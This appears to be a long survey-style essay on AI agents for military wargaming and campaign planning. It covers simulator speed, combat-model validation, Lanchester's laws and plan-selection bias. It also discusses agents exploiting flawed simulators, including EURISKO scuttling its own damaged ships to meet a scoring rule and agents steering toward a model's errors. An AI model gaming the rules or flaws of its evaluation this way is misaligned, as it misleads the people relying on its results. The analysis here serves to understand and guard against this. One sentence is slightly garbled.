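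Black then placed a learned manager over scripted units, and performance improved. When every level was learned, the hierarchy showed no improvement in initial tests. This may be because the scripts had already played better than the learned agents at the unit level, and a manager can achieve little with unreliable units. All of these tests used very small boards. Even a perfectly trained hierarchy finds only the best plan that its division of labour allows, which, as Black and Darken point out, may not be the best plan for the whole problem.

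### From a battle to a campaign

An operational plan links many actions like the river crossing, often over months. A 90-day campaign with orders every six hours has 360 decision points. With $10^{12}$ possible joint orders at each point, there are $10^{4320}$ possible sequences, not counting orders for aircraft or ships.

Scripts, separate decisions and hierarchies all depend on splitting the problem into parts, but the parts of a campaign are linked in many ways. Logistics connects decisions that are weeks apart. Fuel that the brigade burns at the river is unavailable for the advance three weeks later, so an agent that plans the crossing by itself will tend to use too much. Operating in several domains also creates links, because the aircraft that could suppress Red's artillery at the river may also have to protect a convoy at sea. Human staffs divide such work only partly. When a US air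 operations centre writes its master air attack plan, which sets out the missions for a given period, a separate cell plans each type of mission. The cells sit together to coordinate, as Walsh and colleagues describe.

Diplomacy can add players beyond Blue and Red. Goodman and colleagues mention wargames with a neutral supranational force, or with a "Pink" side that may join Blue or Red depending on events. A third player can then decide which of the others wins, and negotiation may matter more than manoeuvre. In 2020 they found relatively little academic work on games where more than two players interact and communicate. Diplomatic actions are also hard to represent as a list of orders. Blue can order a company to one of 400 hexes, but an offer to Pink can combine money, territory, guarantees and timing in any wording the two sides accept.

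A campaign doesn't have a natural last move either. A UK government study of future command and control applies the distinction between finite games, which end, and infinite games, which the players try to keep going, to competition between states. The designer of a campaign game still has to stop it somewhere, which brings back the problem of last-turn gambles.

### Games and command tasks compared

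Walsh and colleagues rated command tasks as having more sources of difficulty than games. They compared ten games and AI test problems, from tic-tac-toe to StarCraft II, with ten command tasks, including air attack planning, nuclear retargeting and Tomahawk missile strike planning. They scored each for ten sources of difficulty, from 0 (absent) to 4 (present to a large extent). In the games, 30 per cent of the scores were above zero, compared with 93 per cent in the command tasks. The median game had 2.5 of the ten difficulties, and the median command task had nine.

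Averaging their ratings shows where the gap lies:

| Source of difficulty | Games | Command tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of decisions | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Size of the problem | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Difficulty of splitting it up | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Changing conditions | 0 | 2.3 |
| Shortage of data | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Incomplete information | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Unclear goals | 0 | 1.1 |
| What is at stake | 0.1 | 2.8 |

Games and real planning problems hardly differ in size. Walsh and colleagues explain that planners at this level can ignore most of the detail. A Tomahawk missile flies through continuous space, for instance, but its planner only has to set waypoints. Human staffs already use the kind of abstraction that an agent needs. Games and real planning differ more in how quickly conditions change, how much data exists, how much the planner can see and how serious a mistake would be.

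The ratings are rough. Balancing a pole on a moving cart, for example, scored 3 for size, the same as Go and higher than StarCraft II. Only one officer rated each command task, while two members of the research team rated each game, so some of the gap between command tasks and games may come from the raters. Simple games such as tic-tac-toe also pull the games' averages down, but the gap remains without them. Bridge has six of the ten difficulties and StarCraft II has five, while every command task has at least eight. As an interim step, Walsh and colleagues suggest starting with command tasks that have fewer of these difficulties, or giving AI only the suitable parts of a larger task.

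### The objection that command is not a choice of moves

Hunter and Bowen (2024), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, reject even AI that only assists with command decisions. They argue that machine learning relies on induction, which generalises from past cases, while war requires abduction, which looks for the best explanation of a few puzzling facts. In their view, one cannot replace the other, so more data or computing power will not help in tactics or strategy.

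At hour 18 of the river crossing, Red's guards suddenly leave the northern bank. In thousands of simulated crossings, guards who left were usually retreating, so a trained agent sends the brigade north. An experienced commander wonders why the guards left and thinks of the dam upstream, which Red may be about to open. The agent cannot account for a flood because the designer left the dam out of the game.

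Armed forces have reason to take the warning seriously. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), militaries have long believed that digital representations can make operations faster and less wasteful, and there is an equally long record of the dangers of that belief.

The best reply is to divide the work between people and machines. In an analogy from The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a machine may predict rain, but a person has to decide whether the risk of getting wet is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella. Black and Darken also want agents to inform human decisions, and their model is "centaur chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team. At hour 18, the commander could do the abduction by listing three explanations for Red's withdrawal: a retreat, an ambush or a flood. The staff would add the flood to the simulator, and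 the agent would play out several responses under each explanation. It might find that sending two companies ahead does little harm if Red is retreating and saves most of the brigade if Red isn't.

Hunter and Bowen's conclusion is broader than their premise supports. The premise also doesn't fully describe game-playing agents, since a tree search works out the consequences of a move from the rules as well as drawing on past cases. Language models don't depend on a fixed list of states and can generate explanations that nobody has listed, though a plausible explanation may still be wrong.

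Their argument is much stronger against an agent confined to a description written before the operation began. Conditions did not change in any of the games Walsh and colleagues rated, but in the crossing somebody has to add the flood to the description while the brigade waits at the river. An agent that plans with a forward model could use the new rules as soon as the staff entered them. One that relies only on a trained policy would probably need more training first, and Blue's next orders are due at hour 24.

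## Getting enough simulated experience

If the agent at the river has to retrain before hour 24, it will use simulated crossings. The staff need to know how many crossings retraining will require and how long each one takes to simulate.

### Why learning and search need so many games

A single run of a plan shows little, because luck may have decided it. If a plan succeeds with probability $p$, the success rate measured over $N$ runs has a standard error of

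$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For a plan that works about half the time, the standard error of the estimated success rate is 5 percentage points after 100 simulated runs and 1 point after 2,500. The staff would need about 5,000 runs of each plan to distinguish a 52 per cent success rate from a 50 per cent one with reasonable confidence.

Search needs many simulated games at every decision, because it compares the available orders by running the game ahead many times. Learning needs enough games to prepare the agent for any situation it might face. A training game may give only one result, at the end, so the agent needs many games to work out which of its orders helped. Each update also changes the policy, so earlier games show how a slightly different agent played, and many methods use a batch of games once and then discard it. Once trained, however, a policy can choose an order almost instantly,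 while search needs computing time for every move.

For learning, what matters is how many whole games finish per day. Dota 2 ran at about half its normal speed while OpenAI Five trained, as Goodman and colleagues point out, and OpenAI made up for this by running games on a huge number of processors. Search needs a simulator that is fast and that it can also copy in mid-game. The survey gives these figures for the best-known agents:

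| Agent | Game | Training |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | Up to 200 years of play per agent, in 14 days |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | Ten months on 51,000 processors |
| AlphaZero | Chess, Go and shogi | More than $250,000 for one run |
| MuZero | Chess, Go and shogi | About $288,000 for one run |
| MuZero | Atari games | About $3,840 for one run |

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned without human games. MuZero, a later DeepMind agent, also learned its own model of each game. The dollar figures are rough. The larger MuZero estimate is based on running 1,000 of Google's AI chips for 36 hours at $8 an hour each, and neither MuZero figure includes the experiments before the final run. For AlphaStar, the survey cites an estimate of several million dollars, including the salaries of about 30 developers.

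### Simulators built for people

Military simulators are usually designed for human users. *AI-Enabled Conflict Simulation*, part of the documentation for the agent-training library Abmarl, describes the problem this creates in JCATS, a military conflict simulator. JCATS's interactive mode runs slowly so that a user can keep up, which makes it too slow for reinforcement learning. Its batch mode requires plan files scripted in advance, so an agent couldn't change its orders as the battle developed.

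Larger models can be slow for other reasons. The US Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force use STORM, a simulation with random outcomes, to analyse whole campaigns. In *Advancing the Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Synthetic Theater Operations*, Sanchez, Lucas and colleagues (2022) write that building, running and analysing STORM scenarios can be complex and time-consuming. They looked for ways to get meaningful results from as few runs as possible, whereas reinforcement learning usually needs many.

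Copying a simulator in mid-game is also difficult. A program written to run one battle at a time may keep parts of the situation in a database, in the display or in lists that several components share, and a copy has to duplicate all of these parts. If the copy still shares a list of surviving companies with the original, companies destroyed in a trial run will disappear from the live game too.

Suppose the staff's simulator plays the 72-hour river crossing in ten minutes, which is 432 times as fast as real time. A million crossings would take 19 years on one machine and 69 days on 100. To finish in a day on 100 machines, each crossing would have to take less than nine seconds.

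Search would need far fewer runs than learning. Searching all 12 rounds would take about three days of computing, compared with 69 days for learning, but much of it would finish after the orders were due. At 100 runs each, Blue's 64 combinations of scripted tactics would take about 11 hours to simulate on the 100 machines. The staff could do that for the opening orders before the operation. The search for the hour 6 orders would take nearly ten hours, though, and Blue has only six hours between rounds. Later searches would be shorter because less of the crossing would remain to simulate, but they would not finish within six hours until hour 36.

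### Connecting an agent to an existing simulator

The most direct remedy is to keep the simulator and write a wrapper, a layer of software through which an agent can read the situation and give orders. Goodman and colleagues wanted every wargame to offer the same interface, so that researchers could try a new algorithm on many wargames without rewriting it for each. They sketched a set of commands, some required and some optional. The main ones would work like this at the river:

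| Command | Use in the river crossing |
|---|---|
| `apply(actions)` | Give orders to all 12 companies |
| `step()` | Move time forward, for instance to the next round |
| `copy()` | Duplicate the crossing as it stands at hour 30 |
| `observationFilter(unit)` | Report only what one company can see |
| `assume(data)` | Add a guess, such as three Red companies behind the northern ridge |

A search program would test an order by calling `copy()`, then `apply(actions)`, then `step()` until the crossing ends. The interface also requires a "headless" mode, in which the simulator runs without graphics or slow database access. `copy()` is optional because pure reinforcement learning doesn't need it and adding it to an old simulator may take too much work.

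For that reason the survey also recommended a new software platform for future wargames, with speed and copying built in. Sharing its code for units, command structures and visibility across land, sea and air games would cost less than building each game separately. Paying a commercial publisher to adapt an existing game would use the publisher's engineers, but the defence customer might lose some control over later changes.

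In work at the US Army Research Laboratory, Goecks and colleagues could not find a simulator that was realistic, faster than real time, able to run many copies in parallel, and easy for an agent to control and a designer to vary. They therefore adapted OpSim, a planning simulator, by adding a wrapper. This let them run 212,000 battles in 44 hours with 39 parallel workers, or one battle every 29 seconds per worker. The trained agent lost an average of 0.4 units per battle and destroyed 8.4 enemy units, while a commander following expert rules lost about 4 and destroyed 5.4.

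The StarCraft II version of the same scenario ran only 12,800 battles a day on 35 processors. The agents needed over 40 million training steps and the game produced 8 million a day, so a training run took at least five days. At OpSim's rate, a million river crossings would take about nine days. The battles may have differed in length and detail, but a military simulator doesn't have to be slower than a commercial game.

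Other teams have connected learning software to more widely used simulators. Slides from SERC (2025), a US defence research centre run by universities, present RL-SAF, which links a reinforcement learning algorithm to the Army's OneSAF simulator. For the RAND study *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) connected learning software to AFSIM, a standard US Department of Defense combat simulator. Their agents planned highly simplified attacks on surface-to-air missiles and learned to cooperate, with strike aircraft exploiting the effect of jammers or decoys on a missile site.

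The RAND agents were also prone to "learning collapse", in which the policy loses what it had learned. On a slow simulator, one collapse can waste weeks of computing. Zhang and colleagues saw proximal policy optimisation, the method OpenAI Five used, as a step in the right direction because it limits how far each update can change the policy. In a typical setting, an update gains nothing from raising the probability of a successful action by more than 20 per cent. The researchers could not say how much computing a realistic mission would take, with dozens of aircraft against dozens of missile sites.

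A project called BrainSTORM, reported in 2021, set out to apply reinforcement learning to STORM. It began with small problems taken from a campaign and planned to increase their size and complexity gradually, working towards a tournament in which non-experts with AI support would play expert teams without it. Starting small reduces the number of computationally demanding campaign runs. It also postpones the hardest part, because an agent that handles each problem well may still mismanage the links between them.

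### Rebuilding the simulator for speed

Rewriting a simulator can make it thousands of times faster if the rules are simple enough. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes such a rewrite for an online strategy game in which two players build up armies on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells and search for each other's base through fog of war. An earlier simulator of the game ran 8,800 turns a second on a computer running 64 processes. The new one reached 684,000 on the same computer. Running entirely on a graphics processor (GPU), it played 262,144 games at once at a combined 42.8 million turns a second.

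The agent trained for seven days on four GPUs, without human games or hand-designed rewards. Running on a laptop, it came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the game's public ladder, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The 672 GPU-hours of training would cost about $5,400 at the $8 an hour that Goodman and colleagues assumed for Google's chips. That excludes the development runs, but it is a small fraction of the estimates for AlphaStar and for MuZero on board games.

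Training used only a small part of the simulator's top speed because the network also had to choose moves and learn from them. In 24-hour tests on one GPU, the most efficient version played about 2.5 billion turns, or 29,000 a second. At the game's normal pace, that would take 39 years. The old simulator would have needed more than three days just to play those turns, so rewriting it removed a bottleneck. After that, the learning itself was the slow part, and a still faster simulator would have helped little.

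Even at this speed, the agent could not start with the full game. An untrained player moving at random almost never finds and captures a distant base, so it has almost no wins to learn from. Straka and colleagues began with bases two to six cells apart and moved them further apart in stages as the agent improved. An agent learning the river crossing might similarly need to start with a narrow river and a weak Red.

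Generals.io is unusually easy to rebuild. When two armies meet, the program subtracts the smaller from the larger, with no element of chance. The new simulator also matched the original exactly on 10,000 recorded games, cell by cell and turn by turn. The river crossing has a similar number of cells, but its simulator may also have to calculate lines of sight, artillery fire and ferry loads. Leaving out those details would make it faster but possibly inaccurate, and there is no original engine to check it against.

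Zhang and colleagues recommend tuning simulations to balance speed against accuracy. One way is to use two simulators, one simplified and one detailed. If the simplified one took a millisecond to simulate a crossing, it could run a million crossings in 17 minutes. The staff could then run the best 20 plans 100 times each in the detailed simulator, which would take a little over three hours on 100 machines. This works as long as the simplified simulator ranks plans roughly correctly, because a good plan ranked near the bottom would never be tested in the detailed one.

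### Learning an approximate simulator

Developers can train a neural network to imitate a slow simulator instead of rewriting the simulator by hand. MuZero does something close to this. It uses recorded play to learn a compact model that predicts the reward, the likely next moves and the chance of winning, then runs a tree search inside that model. The model can leave out anything on the screen that doesn't affect the result, such as a wall's texture.

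A network of this kind is usually fast and easy for a program to copy, so it would be useful where a military simulator is slow and hard to copy. But it needs examples to learn from. MuZero's board-game training used 1,000 chips to generate games and 16 to learn from them. Running on 100 machines, the staff's simulator could generate 10,000 crossings in about 17 hours. A model trained on those might predict ordinary crossings well but be badly wrong about a crossing under smoke at night if none of the examples included one.

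### Searching without training

Search can play sensibly without any training. The winners of the MicroRTS competitions, and of similar competitions on the GVGAI platform, mostly used planning and search, with little reinforcement learning. They faced some unfamiliar maps and had only 40 to 100 milliseconds per move on a single processor. Goodman and colleagues take this as evidence that search copes better with a changed scenario, since a learned policy needs some retraining after any substantial change. However, most military simulators lack the fast forward models that these games had.

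A planner can avoid copying by searching over complete plans. Schwartz and colleagues' tool starts with one plan for each side. It repeatedly changes the friendly plan, runs a combat simulation called DAVINCI from the beginning, and uses the result to look for further improvements. At the river, testing 1,000 plans once each would take 100 minutes on 100 machines. Testing each plan 30 times, to reduce the effect of luck, would take 50 hours. The search also produces a fixed schedule, which might send the reserve north at hour 30 even if the northern bridge is already gone.

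Search and learning can also improve each other, as they did in AlphaZero. The program uses search to play strong games, trains a network on them, and then uses the improved network to guide the next round of search. The survey calls this expert iteration and suggests it for wargames, but the method needs a copyable simulator and enough computing power to train the network.

### Planning within six hours

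The simulation mode of AGAMOTTO, the US Army prototype for squad leaders, takes a route that the leader has drawn in the Tactical Assault Kit, a widely used military map application, and plays it out in a simulator called RIDE. This worked in near real time for a single squad. Such a playback needs only a few runs, so speed is hardly an obstacle. Corbett thinks it could help a leader estimate movement times, firing ranges and casualties. But RIDE's soldiers cannot enter or take cover in buildings, a serious gap for a fight in a village, and they cannot call for artillery or mortar fire.

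Generating a plan was much harder. Early attempts ran for more than eight hours and usually reached the limit on training steps before settling on a policy. In the 3.8-hour run at 50 times normal speed, one copy of the simulation could supply at most 190 hours of fighting, or about eight days. AlphaStar had 200 years. More experience might have helped, but the agent's rewards had levelled off, so more of the same training could well have produced the same poor plan.

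Corbett proposes starting from the leader's own plan as a remedy. AlphaStar is some evidence for starting from human play, since it reached Grandmaster level only when its training began with human games. The Generals.io agent shows that starting from human play isn't always necessary, but it had days to train and a far faster simulator.

Corbett suggests two methods. One, generative adversarial imitation learning, trains a second network to tell the leader's actions from the agent's and rewards the agent for fooling it. This brings the agent closer to the leader's plan but gives it no direct reason to improve on it. The other, advantage-weighted actor-critic, keeps the mission rewards. It learns from each recorded action with a weight of

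$$\exp\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $A(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average in state $s$, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the method favours good actions. With $\lambda$ at 1, an action that is 2 points better than average counts about seven times as much as an average one. The agent can therefore keep the good parts of the leader's plan and replace the rest.

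Corbett had not yet tested either method. Goodman and colleagues warn that simple imitation can fail badly once an agent deviates even slightly from its examples. The squad leader would supply only one example, which would not show what to do if the squad came under fire halfway along the route. The agent could learn this from the mission rewards, but only by trial and error within the same six hours.

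## Checking the combat model and catching agents that exploit it

More simulated crossings help only if the combat model is roughly right. If the model underestimates losses on the water, further training only makes the agent better at exploiting that error, and the staff will receive a confident recommendation to ferry troops under fire.

### What validation would take

Validation compares a simulator's results with the part of the world it represents. The Pentagon has detailed rules for this in weapons testing. *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation* (2016), a memorandum from its operational test office (DOT&E), required testers to state which measures they would use to match live data with simulated data. *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) has since replaced it. DOT&E also has test agencies accredit each model for a specific use, so approval for one purpose doesn't carry over to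 another.

That last rule matters for game-playing agents. Goodman and colleagues judged *Command* and *Flashpoint Campaigns* accurate enough to suggest how a fight within a larger wargame might turn out, or whether a branch of the game is worth examining more closely. In those uses, a person sees each result and can overrule it. Letting an agent search thousands of plans for the best score is a much more demanding use of the same software.

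Testers of a new missile can fire it several times and compare the real miss distances with the simulated ones. To check a simulated crossing the same way, the staff at the river would need records of real crossings by similar forces, with the starting positions, orders, weather and result of each. If the simulator gave a plan a 60 per cent chance of success, ruling out a true chance of 50 per cent with reasonable confidence would take about 200 comparable crossings, far more than any army has on record.

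Weapons also change between wars. The 1991 Gulf War was producing a lot of data on deployment and air operations, but Davis and Blumenthal (1991) predicted in *The Base of Sand Problem* that it would be of limited value for thinking about the next generation of battlefield. Some of what decides a battle is also hard to measure. A company that holds out for a day under one commander may break within an hour under another. Davis and Blumenthal complained that ground-combat simulations typically calculated losses in great detail but reduced command, tactics and other "soft factors" to stereotypes in the input data, although history shows that these factors are among the main causes of victory and defeat.

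### The "base of sand"

Paul Davis, an analyst at RAND, and Donald Blumenthal, a consultant to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had both built military models. They concluded that many of the Pentagon's models rested on "a base of sand". Little money went into collecting evidence about combat. Organisations often accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one, but faster, or because it agreed with the impressions of the most senior officer concerned. Detailed models often predicted losses far higher than any in history.

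Some combat models misled officers. A large hex assigned average terrain could make a region look impenetrable when it had a way through. Many theater-level wargames also undervalued surprise, fast manoeuvre and flank attacks, so officers wrongly concluded that an offensive fails without a large numerical advantage. An agent trained on such a game would learn the same lesson. In November 1990, when the United States was considering a ground offensive to retake Kuwait, most models in use dealt almost entirely with American forces on the defensive.

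Davis and Blumenthal wanted analysts to use combat models to explore possibilities and to stop treating the results as answers. They pointed out that the outcomes of past battles bear no relationship to the raw ratio of forces, but begin to make sense once a model adjusts for terrain, preparation and training. Some of those adjustments are known only after the battle, so a model that fits past battles may still predict future ones badly. They preferred the term "evaluation" to "validation", which suggests a certainty that nobody can have about combat.

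Their evidence was examples from their own experience and a small workshop in 1989, not a systematic survey of the Pentagon's models. But others had reached similar conclusions. In a 1975 RAND study, quoted in the Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017), John Stockfisch called for moving a large share of talent from building models to empirical work. *DOD Simulations* (1987), by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, examined three Army air-defence simulations and found that they represented real combat only to a limited extent.

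Later audits also found weak checking. In 2005 GAO reviewed the models behind a Pentagon study of military transport needs. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the analysts had not used current independent validation procedures and had documented little of the "equivalent" process they used instead. The Pentagon largely agreed, but noted that it had relied on many of the same models for two decades without anyone questioning their credibility. Long use shows that people accept a model but doesn't show that it is right. GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019) found that the Pentagon's analysis still did not give senior leaders the support they needed to decide what forces to have.

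These audits mostly concern how the Pentagon checks and uses its models, and they don't measure how accurate the predictions are. The charge is also still disputed. Three analysts replied to the Dupuy Institute in a military operations research journal in 2018, in an article the institute describes as partly a rebuttal.

### How a small error changes the winner

The engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of attrition in 1914, and versions of it are still common in combat models. Let $B$ and $R$ be the numbers of Blue and Red companies still fighting. Each Blue company destroys $b$ Red companies an hour, and each Red company destroys $r$ Blue companies an hour:

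$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -rR, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = -bB$$

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that $bB^2 - rR^2$ stays constant throughout the fight. If both sides fight to the finish, Blue therefore wins when

$$bB_0^2 > rR_0^2,$$

where $B_0$ and $R_0$ are the starting numbers. This is Lanchester's square law.

In the river crossing, Blue has 12 companies and Red has 10, so Blue wins if $r/b$ is below $144/100$, or 1.44. Red's companies are dug in behind a river, so the staff might reasonably think each is worth about one and a half of Blue's. The result depends on what "about" means:

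| Red company's effectiveness compared with Blue's ($r/b$) | Winner | Companies left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Blue | 4.9 |
| 1.4 | Blue | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | Red | 2.0 |
| 1.7 | Red | 3.9 |

Raising the ratio from 1.4 to 1.5, a change of 7 per cent, turns a Blue victory into a Red one. No staff knows the fighting value of the enemy's companies to within 7 per cent. The result is this sensitive only because the sides are closely matched. Against five Red companies, Blue would win at any ratio up to 5.76, and a moderate error in the ratio would change Blue's losses but not the winner.

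The form of the equations can matter as much as the numbers in them. The square law assumes that everyone can see and aim at the enemy. If both sides fire blindly into an area, a crowded target loses more, and each side's losses depend on both $B$ and $R$. Then $bB - rR$ stays constant, which is Lanchester's linear law, and Blue wins only if $r/b$ is below 1.2. At a ratio of 1.3, Blue wins under the square law with nearly four companies left but loses under the linear law. A real crossing would contain both kinds of fire. A law that holds for companies also may not hold for divisions. *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rules in Ground Combat* (Davis, 1995) started from the square law at one level of detail and found that whether any such law applied at the next level up depended on how quickly the sides could gather information, decide and move, compared with the length of the battle.

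### What planning in a wrong model can cost

Errors in a model also accumulate over time. Reinforcement learning theory has a standard bound on the damage, often called the simulation lemma. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that is best in the simulator, $V^{\hat\pi}$ the total discounted reward it would really earn, and $V^*$ the most that any policy could really earn. Then

$$V^* - V^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

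This version assumes that the simulator has the rewards right, that each reward lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and that $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The error $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the real and simulated probabilities of any set of next states. (Some textbooks measure the gap by adding up all the differences in probability, which doubles $\varepsilon$ and removes the 2.)

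At each step, the simulated operation diverges from the real one with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. After that, the rest of the simulation may be wrong, and the remaining reward can be up to $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps count, so the bound contains the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The factor of 2 appears because the simulated value may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one. If the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ becomes ten times as long, the bound becomes about a hundred times as large. The total reward available grows only tenfold, so the possible loss as a share of it also grows about tenfold.

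The river crossing is simpler to analyse without discounting, counting only final success or failure. Over $T$ rounds, theHuman-readable bound is then that the best plan in the simulator has a real chance of success at most $2T\varepsilon$ below that of the best real plan. With 12 rounds and an $\varepsilon$ of 1 per cent, that is 24 percentage points. With the same $\varepsilon$ and the 360 decision points of a 90-day campaign, the bound is 720 points, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't fall by more than 100.

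This is a worst case. Many errors cancel out, and a commander who sees the operation going wrong can change the plan. But the staff can't use the model's average error instead of its largest, because an agent searches for whatever scores well and so tends to steer towards situations where the model errs in its favour, however rare those were in the tests. The staff also can't know what $\varepsilon$ is without validating the model.

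### Selection error among plans

Choosing among many plans inflates the winner's score even when the simulator has no bias at all. Suppose that the staff compare 1,000 plans, each of which would really succeed half the time. The simulator gets each plan's chance of success wrong by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. It is as likely to be too harsh as too generous, and its errors for different plans are independent. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best-looking plan will therefore appear to succeed about

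$$50 + 3.24 \times 8 \approx 76 \text{ per cent}$$

of the time. It would really succeed 50 per cent of the time, like all the others. A longer search makes the gap wider:

| Plans compared | Apparent success of the best-looking plan | True success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 62% | 50% |
| 100 | 70% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 81% | 50% |

Running each plan more often in the same simulator would not help, because the extra runs would only average out random variation, and the 8 points come from the combat model.

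Plans differ in quality, so searching is still worthwhile. If their true chances of success vary around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best-looking of 1,000 plans will appear to succeed about 79 per cent of the time but will really succeed about 56 per cent of the time. A plan picked at random would succeed about 50 per cent of the time, and the best plan available about 63 per cent. The staff would be right to prefer the best-looking plan to a random one, but they would badly overestimate its chances. A commander might then accept heavy risks elsewhere to support a crossing, when knowing that its true chance was 56 per cent would have led them to refuse.

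The independence assumption makes these figures somewhat pessimistic, because near-copies of a plan share most of their errors and 1,000 plans may amount to far fewer independent draws. But a trained agent tries many more than 1,000 variations, and a combat model's errors may not be normally distributed. For example, one badly written rule for ferries can add 40 points to any plan that uses it.

### EURISKO's fleets

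An early example of a program taking advantage of a military game's rules comes from a hobby tournament. In the Trillion Credit Squadron contest of *Traveller*, a science-fiction role-playing game, each player designed a fleet of spaceships within a fixed budget and fought it against the others. Douglas Lenat of Stanford University had written EURISKO, a program that discovered its own rules of thumb. EURISKO designed fleets, simulated battles between them and used the results to improve the designs.

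EURISKO's fleet won the 1981 national tournament easily, as the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* recounts. The other players had laughed at the fleet, according to an account by the writer Eric Drexler reproduced in *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet*, and nobody connected with the program had played the game before. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, posted by collins355, lists 96 ships, 75 of them the same slow, armoured missile ship. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, but Lenat won again with a different fleet. By his account, the new rules rewarded a fleet's average agility, so the fleet destroyed its own damaged ships to bring the average back up.

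How much of this the program did is uncertain. Lenat credited himself with 60 per cent of the win and EURISKO with 40, and *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suggests that even 40 may be too high. The split hardly matters here, because a person and a program searching the rules together found the same kind of exploit that an agent finds alone.

The fleet was a good design for the tournament, where only the rules mattered. It would have become a simulator exploit if a navy had taken it as advice. The second win should worry a simulator's designers more than the first, because after they close one gap in the rules, the agent will search the new rules just as thoroughly, and the repair may have opened another gap. A badly weighted score is a separate problem, and it did not occur here because the score rewarded victory, which was what the players wanted.

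### AlphaDogfight

The issue arose in a realistic simulator in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams trained agents to fly an F-16 in one-on-one gun fights, in an arena built by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. In the laboratory's own account, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) explain that the problem suited reinforcement learning because the rules were fixed and the simulation ran much faster than real time. In August 2020 the winning agent, Falco, from the small company Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 instructor 5–0.

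Falco won largely by turning hard at the start and shooting at its opponent nearly head-on. It is hard to tell how much that depended on the simulator. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* reports that US training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other and restrict shots from the front. The simulation had no such limits, and both aircraft routinely broke them. But the limits exist for safety in training and would not apply in a war. The defeated pilot said that the rules had given him habits the agent could exploit, and that in combat he would love an autonomous aircraft to take that shot. To that extent, the agent had found a real weakness in how people train.

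Other parts of the victory owed more to the simulator. The arena had no real gun. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone that stretched 3,000 feet from its nose, with no bullets to run out of or to arrive late. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built the runner-up for Lockheed Martin, give the rate of damage at a distance of $d$ feet as

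$$\frac{3000-d}{2500} \text{ per second, for } 500 \le d \le 3000$$

The agents also received the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft without sensor noise. Perfect information makes it far easier to hold a fast-closing target inside a thin cone, and fractions of a second decided many of the fights. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Artificial Intelligence and air combat* points out that the fights also involved no missiles, radar, wingmen or concerns about fuel.

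Pope and colleagues also found that tiny numerical differences can change a result. When they moved their agent to a different type of graphics processor, without changing the simulator, the same network with the same inputs produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million. The aircraft took new commands 50 times a second, so the differences built up, and some wins became losses. The team fixed this by cutting the numbers off after a few decimal places, but there is no similarly simple fix for a combat model whose coefficients are wrong by 10 per cent.

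### From the simulator to the X-62A

Agents of this kind have since flown real aircraft. In December 2022 they controlled the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, with a safety pilot on board. DARPA (2023) reported no major issues but "some differences" from the simulated results. In September 2023 the aircraft began flying dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. In nose-to-nose engagements, the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the engineers retrained agents daily and reprogrammed the flights overnight, and that neither DARPA nor the Air Force would disclose who won.

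A 2025 project called Have Remy tested whether agents trained in simulation could fly a real aircraft. Lockheed Martin trained dozens of agents to evade missiles in simplified simulations with randomly varied physics, and the best then moved through more detailed ones. At least five agents flew on the X-62A that autumn. Aerospace America reports that they mostly behaved as they had in simulation, though one banked right and pushed the nose down to go left, lifting the crew out of their seats. Participants agreed that the agents had successfully moved to real flight.

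The information agents receive has also become more realistic. In trials announced in August 2026, agents used data from an infrared sensor pod to fly 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). By September, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. This progress largely answers the doubts sceptics raised in 2020 about AI flying fighters at close quarters.

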